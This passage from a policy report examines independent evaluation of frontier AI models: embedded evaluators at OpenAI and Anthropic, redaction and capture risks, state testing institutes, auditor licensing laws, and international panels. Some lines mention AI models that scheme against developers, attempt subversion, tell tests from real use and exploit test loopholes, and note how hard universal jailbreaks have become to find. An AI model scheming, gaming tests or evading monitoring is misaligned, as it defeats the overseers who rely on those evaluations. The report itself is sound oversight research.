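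Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

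Advance approval could discourage the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from. Someone who thinks a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to speak up if the company will know about the conversation.

### Redaction, delay and retaliation

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

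An engineer might mention that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it would also give the company some control over the evidence that interviews are good at producing, since many decisions are not logged.

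Transluce has editorial control of its report but cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because risks that arise before release are one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company. Transluce will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over OpenAI will see them. Governments and the public will see only the published report.

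A company can also control a report by delaying it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers routinely give software companies such time so that attackers cannot use a flaw before the company repairs it. The delay makes less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because attackers could not exploit that finding.

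None of the terms Transluce lists protects it from a lawsuit or from losing later work. It can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment, but the two sides have not settled the details. In the incentive model described earlier, F stood for the value of a future engagement, and Transluce already knows what that engagement would be. METR is less exposed financially because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it still needs each company's consent for access.

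Evaluators also depend on employees who can speak without fear. OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety before it announced the programme. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. NPR reports that the three later expressed concern that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of employee-like access, which Korbak called an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The dismissals, whatever the reasons for them, may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

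### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

The arrangements at OpenAI were too new by early December 2026 to have produced reports, but METR had already published several assessments of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October, was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report of August 2026, and the reviewers did not have employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

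Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

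The review supports giving evaluators access to confidential evidence, since readers of the public report could not have learned about those examples. It is weaker support for having evaluators work inside the company, because Jurkovic and colleagues needed only a document. They call their review "relatively lightweight", and reviewers cannot get answers to follow-up questions from a document alone.

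### METR's November assessment of research acceleration

In its next assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This is a pressing safety question because a company whose models help build their successors may soon have systems it has had little time to test. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or about half a year of one person's work. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data.

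METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
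| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers noise in the scores but not the choice of method, which matters more at the lower end. A rate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR gets a lower figure when it includes other developers' models. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR would not be surprised if the true overall figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain too.

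Readers have little chance of narrowing the range themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

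Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and the redactions do not seem to have softened METR's verdict. But the right to redact "any non-public information" is much broader than the Forum's condition, which permits redactions only to protect a few critical interests. It also means the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that, METR says, often had several plausible interpretations. Having a second evaluator with the same access check the findings would help, because the two teams could report any disagreement without revealing the evidence.

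In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This was auditing in the full sense, because METR applied Anthropic's stated criterion and reached a different judgement.

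METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In public, Anthropic had reported a large speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the confidential text was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public wording hid how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was, though it was not false.

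On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests METR's assessment may have somewhat influenced Anthropic's conclusion, though Anthropic could have reached it from its own data.

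### Whether insiders become too friendly

In Krywko's article, Maurice Chiodo warns that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also thinks a proposal that reserves the right to redact from the start has already failed on safety, and Edwards expects companies to base their redactions on political and commercial reasons.

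METR disagreed with Anthropic on important points and stated how much evidence was missing, so its reports do not read like the work of captured auditors. This is only mildly reassuring, because the October reviewers had not worked under the new arrangement and the November team had been there for eleven weeks. Friendships may matter more after two years. Moore and colleagues found that getting to know a client made little difference, but their short laboratory experiment provides little evidence about colleagues who share an office for months.

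Auditors also need access to people, as Chiodo insists, and it is difficult to give them that without some risk that they befriend the staff they talk to. An evaluation organisation could reduce this risk by rotating its on-site staff and having colleagues who have never worked at the company write the final judgement. Those colleagues would know less about the evidence, so they would need to be able to question the on-site team.

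Redaction is harder to defend against Edwards's criticism. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable, but a company can usually find another reason, such as competition, to remove an embarrassing detail. An outside referee with access to the unredacted report could check whether each redaction meets written criteria. Transluce's route to the board committee comes closest to this, although the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation and is not neutral.

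Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. Apollo proposes that a developer state its safety claims and let the evaluator try to confirm or refute each one. Its assignment at OpenAI follows this plan and covers four claims, one of which is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear counterexample in the logs would refute that claim. Confirming it would be much harder, because Apollo would have to know that the logs were complete and that its search had missed nothing.

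The companies in these cases volunteered, chose the evaluators and helped to write the terms, so the cases cannot show how a company with more to hide would behave or how often companies have turned evaluators away. But METR's work at Anthropic is enough to show that a frontier developer can let outsiders examine confidential evidence and then publish a less favourable judgement than its own.

### Why universities are missing

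No university appears to have access comparable to METR's at Anthropic. None of OpenAI's four evaluators is a university. Anthropic was in early talks with SecureBio, Accenture and Hugging Face, which are not universities either. Academics take part mostly through other organisations. Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, for example, leads Transluce.

One likely reason is that companies invited evaluators they already knew. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and Apollo had done joint research with OpenAI on models that scheme against their developers. Anthropic wants evaluators who are experts in how tests of frontier models go wrong, and that expertise is hard to gain without earlier access. A university that starts now is at a disadvantage even if its researchers are just as able.

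The terms also suit specialist organisations better than universities. Apollo can send six people to OpenAI for four months, but few university laboratories could spare six experienced researchers in the middle of an academic year. Many universities refuse contracts that let a sponsor restrict publication. In the United States they also have a legal reason to refuse, because fundamental research is exempt from export controls only if researchers are free to publish it. Such universities would struggle to agree, as Transluce did, not to publish results on internal-only models. A rule against working with rival companies would also be awkward for a department whose staff and students have ties to several of them.

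Universities could more easily take on smaller assignments. Reviewing a confidential risk report, as METR did in October, requires security and judgement but not months on site. A professor could do it alongside teaching if the contract allowed publication. The red-teaming exercise at OpenAI took two people three weeks, which would fit into a summer vacation.

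## Government testing institutes and their university partners

Universities play a larger part in governments' AI testing than in AI companies' own programmes. Singapore put its official institute inside a university, and academics do much of the research for the institutes in India and Canada. Britain and the United States employ their own testers and involve universities through grants, temporary staffing and work on test methods.

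### The state institutes of Britain and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model, but developers voluntarily give it access before release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and its American counterpart with none. The American institute may have reported flaws privately, but the British institute's voluntary access is evidently useful.

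Repeated access also lets it measure change over time. Early in 2025, its testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful questions. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, told the panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026) that they needed seven to ten hours for the latest models in February 2026. A university that tried to repeat this work through ordinary accounts would risk a ban.

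Academics mostly take part by receiving grants. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund whose backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Because a state institute distributes the money, a company cannot easily withdraw funding from a particular research group, though the researchers still know which companies contributed.

The Biden administration founded the American body in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the standards agency NIST. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer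 puts the share closer to one-sixth, probably because it counts half of a two-year loan of $10 million. The center's access to American companies' models depends on voluntary agreements.

In April 2026, the American centre tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The model looked roughly level with them on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report. NIST explains that the centre committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not drop tests on which DeepSeek did well. A Chinese reader could still object that a rival government designed the set.

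Universities can reduce that problem by writing the tests. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British and American institutes jointly assessed another Chinese model using ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The model must try to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Anyone with the necessary skill can inspect the benchmark and run it again.

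### Singapore, India, China and Canada

In May 2024, Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its official AI safety institute. The government had founded the centre two years earlier with S$50 million from its digital regulator and its national research foundation. The institute has led a joint test of two models in ten languages and was one of the evaluators in the double-blind pilot with Google DeepMind. A university centre can therefore do official testing and get a developer to cooperate. But the government could designate another centre if it disliked the results. Singapore also has no frontier developer to protect.

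India's IT ministry announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub, with universities and other partners as spokes. The ministry chooses the themes and pays for projects through the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. It selected eight projects in 2024, before the institute existed, and five more in 2025 from over 400 proposals. The selected projects include work on detecting deepfakes and reducing bias. An auditor could use the resulting tools, but the projects do not involve judging whether a particular developer has met a standard.

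The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, brings together existing institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. That year, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that the association mainly represented China in international discussions and did not seem to run its own tests, although its members do run them. In July 2025, the Shanghai laboratory reported testing Chinese and American models in seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks and self-replication, and found that none had crossed its "red lines". China's internet regulator can require a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, but the association cannot.

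Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The National Research Council, a federal body, carries out projects the government requests. CIFAR, a research charity with substantial public funding, runs a separate C$27 million programme in which academics propose their own topics, and its first round supported ten projects. This arrangement gives academics more freedom than India's does, but it funds research and does not assign anyone a company to audit.

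| Country | Legal form | Main funder | Access to models | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Part of a ministry | The ministry | Voluntary, often before release | The institute |
| United States | Centre within NIST | Congress | Voluntary agreements | NIST, if the administration allows it |
| Singapore | University centre with an official role | Government agencies | Public models and agreements with developers | The institute and its researchers |
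| India | Network led by a ministry | IndiaAI Mission | Mainly public and open models | The ministry, and universities for their own research |
| China | Association of research institutions | Members' own budgets, mostly from the state | Mainly public and open models | Each member |
| Canada | Federal institute with a separate academic programme | Federal government | Mainly public and open models | Academics, and the government for its own projects |

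The six arrangements differ in too many ways for anyone to trace their results to the type of host. Developers credit the British institute with more findings than the American one, for example, but it also has more money, more staff and steadier leadership. Nobody has rechecked a sample of the institutes' results, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, so there is no evidence on whether a university host makes official testing more accurate. A single case can only show that an arrangement is possible, as Singapore's does, or that a particular safeguard can fail.

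### The scientific panel under the EU AI Act

The EU has given outside scientists a formal way to prompt an investigation of a frontier model. Under the AI Act, the European Commission appoints a panel of independent experts to advise its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. In mid-2025, the Commission invited applications for up to 60 places, with renewable two-year terms.

Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems, publish a declaration of their interests, and take no instructions from anyone, including the Commission. How the Commission interprets independence matters because company grants are common among AI professors. A ban on anyone who had ever held a company grant would exclude many of the best candidates, while a ban only on current employees would let in people with large recent grants.

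The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. For example, it could send one if a member at a university finds that a chatbot reliably helps with a step in making a nerve agent. The panel can also send an alert if it suspects that a model belongs under the Act's stricter rules for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

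The Commission then informs a board of national representatives and decides whether to investigate. If it does, it can demand documents and access to the model, including the source code, and it can appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to evaluate the model. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the six national institutes can offer academics anything comparable.

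The panel cannot make the Commission act, however, and the Commission decides who gets another term. The Commission must also consider trade. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he said discriminated against American companies. An alert about an American model would put the Commission in a difficult position, however strong the evidence.

The panel has little track record, because the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only took effect on 2 August 2026. The Act does not require the AI Office to publish alerts, so the public might never hear of one that the Commission decided not to pursue.

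### Laws that would license auditors

American lawmakers have focused on creating a supply of approved auditors. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on third-party audits and independent assessments, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). AB 1405 and SB 813 from that session fit the description, though the legislature may have changed both after its committees analysed them.

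From January 2027, California's AB 1405 would require auditors to register with a state agency before doing certain audits, pay a fee and provide details for public display. The state would also collect reports of misconduct and keep them until ten years after the auditor left the register, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill's text, in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, would require auditors to describe their procedures in enough detail for a third party to check them, and to follow "widely recognized industry standards". Academics are used to describing their methods this way, but the standards requirement is awkward for anyone auditing a frontier developer because the field has few such standards.

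SB 813, which had passed the California senate by 31 votes to 7, would go further. It would create a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to approve "independent verification organisations", which would audit and certify AI systems (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). Companies would take part voluntarily, according to slides from the reading group AI Among Humans. The think tank Fathom sponsored an earlier version of the bill and hoped to become one of the licensed bodies, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*. The idea may still be a good one, but lawmakers should not rely on Fathom alone for advice about how strict the licences should be.

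Shana Mansbach of Fathom told the panel in February 2026 that certification should give a company a "rebuttable presumption" that it had taken proper care, meaning that a court would assume this unless someone suing the company proved otherwise. Mansbach expects competition among verifiers to produce better tests. The evidence from Gujarat suggests a worse result if companies choose their own verifier, since they may prefer the one that grants this legal protection most easily. Another speaker, Hiroki Hibuka of Kyoto University, doubted that executives would pay for audits without a clear economic benefit and suggested that governments buy only verified AI.

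US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million for the American testing centre and have it license verification organisations. Frontier companies would have to retain a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the draft had almost no chance of passing in that Congress, mainly because of a dispute over how far it would override state laws. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the centre in law and raise its funding to $20 million.

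A university could probably qualify under either kind of scheme if it met the same conditions as a private firm. It would need staff who could follow a fixed procedure, legal cover in case a certificate was disputed, and a way to keep the audit separate from its grants from companies. Most universities would find it easier to set up a subsidiary or join a licensed consortium than to make an ordinary department meet these conditions.

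### How politics changed official testing

The American centre lost much of its independence within a few months in 2026. In April, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly in part because Burns had worked for Anthropic. In June, the administration told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. By October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White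 House office.

NIST lists several publications from after the June instruction, including draft guidance and assessments of three Chinese models, so the Associated Press overstates the change when it says that the centre has stopped publishing its research. NIST lists no new assessment devoted to an American model. Foreign readers therefore get official American evidence about the weaknesses of Chinese models, but very little about the models that American companies sell them.

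The centre has also reportedly stopped publishing its findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, a question the president's own AI plan required it to examine. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained about this in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, had already asked the White House to let the centre publish wherever possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Concern from both parties makes the complaint harder to dismiss as partisan. Supporters of the new arrangement reply that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It could, but depending on the president's attention would also make it harder for the centre to publish reports the president dislikes.

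The centre's mandate also favours American companies. The Department of Commerce instructs it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A European regulator could still use the centre's test scores, but would have reason to be wary of its advice on whether Europe needs stricter rules.

Britain's institute changed direction without a change of government. In February 2025, ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. At the same time, they announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The ministry that tests Anthropic's models also wants the company's help and investment. No public evidence shows that this has softened a test result, and the findings credited to the institute suggest it has not.

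### Pressure on the universities themselves

Putting official testing in a university would protect it from politicians only if the university could resist them. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent a revised research agreement to members of its AI safety consortium, which included many universities. The new agreement removed references to "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and added a priority on reducing "ideological bias". Academics who wanted to keep working with the institute had to accept an agenda that had changed with the administration.

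Governments can also use unrelated grants as leverage over an academic auditor, and could punish its university without mentioning the audit. In April 2025, in a dispute unrelated to AI testing, the Trump administration froze about $2.2 billion in research funding for Harvard after the university rejected demands concerning its admissions, hiring and governance. A federal judge ruled in September that the cuts were unlawful retaliation, and the government appealed. The courts gave Harvard some protection, but a laboratory with six months of payroll might not have lasted until the ruling.

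The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied misinformation on social media, is a closer parallel. Congressional Republicans subpoenaed its records, and activists sued over its work with officials and platforms. Stanford spent heavily on legal costs. By mid-2024 the group had lost its leaders and most of its staff, and its funding was running out. The university denied that it was closing the observatory because of this pressure.

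In 2023, Britain's science minister, Michelle Donelan, publicly accused two academics on an advisory group of sharing extremist views, and the national research funder suspended the group. An investigation cleared them. Donelan withdrew the accusation against one of them, and the government paid £15,000 in damages. She headed the department that houses the AI Security Institute. In China, CNN reported in 2020 that universities had told researchers to get official approval before publishing papers on the origin of Covid-19. A foreign government would have to consider whether an unwelcome paper on a Chinese AI model could face the same requirement.

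These cases show that an academic auditor would be safer from government interference with several years' funding paid in advance, more than one government funder, and a contract that lets it publish without a minister's consent. They come from different countries and mostly from other fields, so they cannot show how often such interference happens.

### Why some testing may need the state

The strongest objection to relying on universities is that only a state can compel access to a model and keep dangerous findings secure. Stein and colleagues rate public bodies highly on access for this reason. In 2026, the American government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which no university could have done. But Transformer reports that the government's own testing centre had little influence on the decision, although it seems to have tested the model days earlier. Presidential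 advisers and business leaders had more influence.

Secrecy is sometimes justified too, because a report explaining how a model broke into a power company's network could help an attacker do the same. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, therefore tells security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold and when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Participating companies give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before first releasing it to selected partners.

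The government has also withheld information that looks less dangerous. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that officials finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not immediately explain its measures or how they would report the results. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to hand over key documents about it, despite an agreement to settle a freedom-of-information lawsuit. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but fewer obvious reasons to withhold the procedure for reporting results.

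The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes adding an assessor from among the federally funded research centres, which already have secure premises and staff with security clearances. Its candidates include two university centres, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on AI companies for money, but they would depend on their sponsor, the Department of Defense, which also contains the NSA. Either could competently check the NSA's judgements, but a rival government would be unlikely to consider it independent.

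Clearances also limit which academics can take part. American agencies normally grant them only to citizens, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2019 that about two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programmes at American universities came from abroad. A university could assign the classified work to its cleared professors and leave method development to everyone else, but most of the team would then never see how its methods performed.

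Academics have reviewed secret government work before. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the American government on classified questions, including nuclear weapons, since 1960. Its members choose their own colleagues and keep their university jobs. In 2019, the Pentagon declined to renew the group's contract. JASON survived because the agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile took over the funding. A similar panel for classified AI tests would need a second sponsor from the start.

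## International scientific panels and joint testing

The Chinese government would have no reason to trust a panel of American professors with security clearances, even if they were independent of the NSA. Academics from rival countries do work together on AI risk, but they mostly discuss public research. Since 2023, Chinese and Western computer scientists have agreed on joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Other academics write for two international panels. This work helps scientists agree on methods, but it does not involve inspecting a company's records or judging whether the company broke a rule.

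### The two international panels

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Britain commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 30 governments and international organisations that nominated advisers to comment on the draft. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reviewed it. China nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition, but the United States did not.

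The United Nations created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows no more than two of the 40 members to share a nationality or an employer, and requires all members to disclose their conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

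| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scientists | Britain chose the chair, who leads an independent writing team | The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them for three years |
| Who pays | Mainly the British government | Voluntary donors: so far Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| What governments may change | Their nominees comment, but the writers decide | Nothing in the findings, though the Assembly can change or end the panel's mandate |
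| What evidence it may demand | None | None |
| Subject | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |

Both panels assess published knowledge, and neither inspects companies. They cannot order a test, read a developer's logs or question its staff. The UN panel includes people from the private sector. This is acceptable for a literature review, but those members would be disqualified from auditing their own employers.

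The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, voted against, even though the panel only reads research. It called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian nominee had close links to a state-owned bank. China, Russia and America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, according to the Inquirer.

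Researchers at Umeå University have questioned whether the panel can show that it is independent. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel named its donors but not the amounts or conditions of their contributions, and that it published no declarations of members' interests. They also say it is unclear whether governments can filter its findings, though the UN's own documents resolve this fairly well by ruling out UN review or approval. The complaint about money is stronger. The founding resolution encourages companies as well as states to contribute, so an AI developer could become a donor, and the panel would have to explain how it handled the gift. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism is harder to dismiss as hostility to the idea.

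### What the panels have found about evaluation

Both panels think testing is falling behind AI. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release became harder in 2025, because more models could distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Companies had published frameworks for managing severe risks, but no standardised external audits checked whether they followed them. Stephen Clare, one of the lead writers, told the panel summarised by Digital Watch that it is very difficult to give reliable assurances about safeguards across the huge range of ways people use these models.

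The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It concludes that without independent assessment of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel also wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, rather than the model alone. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

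A government should not count the Safety Report and the UN panel's report as separate confirmations of the point about developers' goodwill. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the Safety Report as its source for that point. The agreement is still informative because 40 members from very different countries put their names to a report that includes the point, although no member had to endorse every sentence.

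Tucker and colleagues find it inconsistent that the UN panel criticises companies for testing themselves but relies on evidence from companies and people close to them. The panel's evidence of rapid progress includes scores on FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark whose questions OpenAI had access to. However, a panel without the power to collect evidence has little else to use. It could grade each piece of evidence by who produced it, as medical reviewers do, and tell readers how its conclusions would change without the companies' own results.

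Both panels also struggle to keep up with AI development. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains that the Safety Report team began publishing shorter updates between editions because one report a year was too slow. For the UN panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommended working-group reports every six months and special reports on urgent topics. Faster reviews would help governments, but they would still describe models in general and could not establish what a particular company did last month.

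### Joint tests by the network of state institutes

State institutes have gone further than the panels by testing the same models together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, ran three exercises in 2024 and 2025, mainly to find out whether testers in different countries could get comparable results.

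| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | General academic knowledge, keeping to the facts in a supplied text, and use of several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Five kinds of harm, in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore and Britain | Open and closed models working as agents | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks |

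In the first exercise, the institutes learned that small differences in how they ran a test could change a model's score. For example, an institute may use a compressed copy of the model or a setting that makes its answers more random. Two institutes can then honestly report different scores for what they both call the same model.

The second exercise was the most relevant to safety. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Human readers and a separate language model judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the automated judgments did not always match the human ones.

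Such disagreement can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 unsafe answers out of 1,000 in English and the same proportion in Kiswahili. An automated judge that is more accurate in English might catch 90 of the unsafe English answers but only 60 of the Kiswahili ones. If it raises no false alarms, it will report unsafe rates of 9% and 6%, making the chatbot appear safer in Kiswahili. Native speakers can correct this by checking a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including answers it passed as safe.

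Translation causes errors too. The United Nations panel cites machine translations into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A test prompt with mistakes like these would measure the wrong thing. Literal accuracy isn't enough, because a realistic fraud scenario may involve mobile payments in Kenya but a bank card in France. University linguists could help more with translating and adapting tests than with most other parts of an audit.

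Agents were even harder to compare. An agent may take dozens of steps, use different tools and fail because a website did not load, so testers have to read the record of what it did as well as the final result. The network focused on these problems with testing methods and did not try to rank the models.

To get comparable results, the institutes would all have to test the same model version on similar equipment, with the same settings, number of attempts and scoring instructions. They would also have to publish enough of their records for others to find out why results differed. A mistake in the shared test design would still affect every institute's results, so it would be useful for one institute to design its own test of the same ability.

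The exercises show that officials from several countries can share tests and discuss disagreements openly. They are weaker evidence that rival states could do the same. China does not belong to the network, and the papers on the second and third exercises list participants from eight countries and the EU but not from the United States. None of the exercises tested whether a developer had broken a rule, and anyone could download most of the models.

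### A global framework for AI audits

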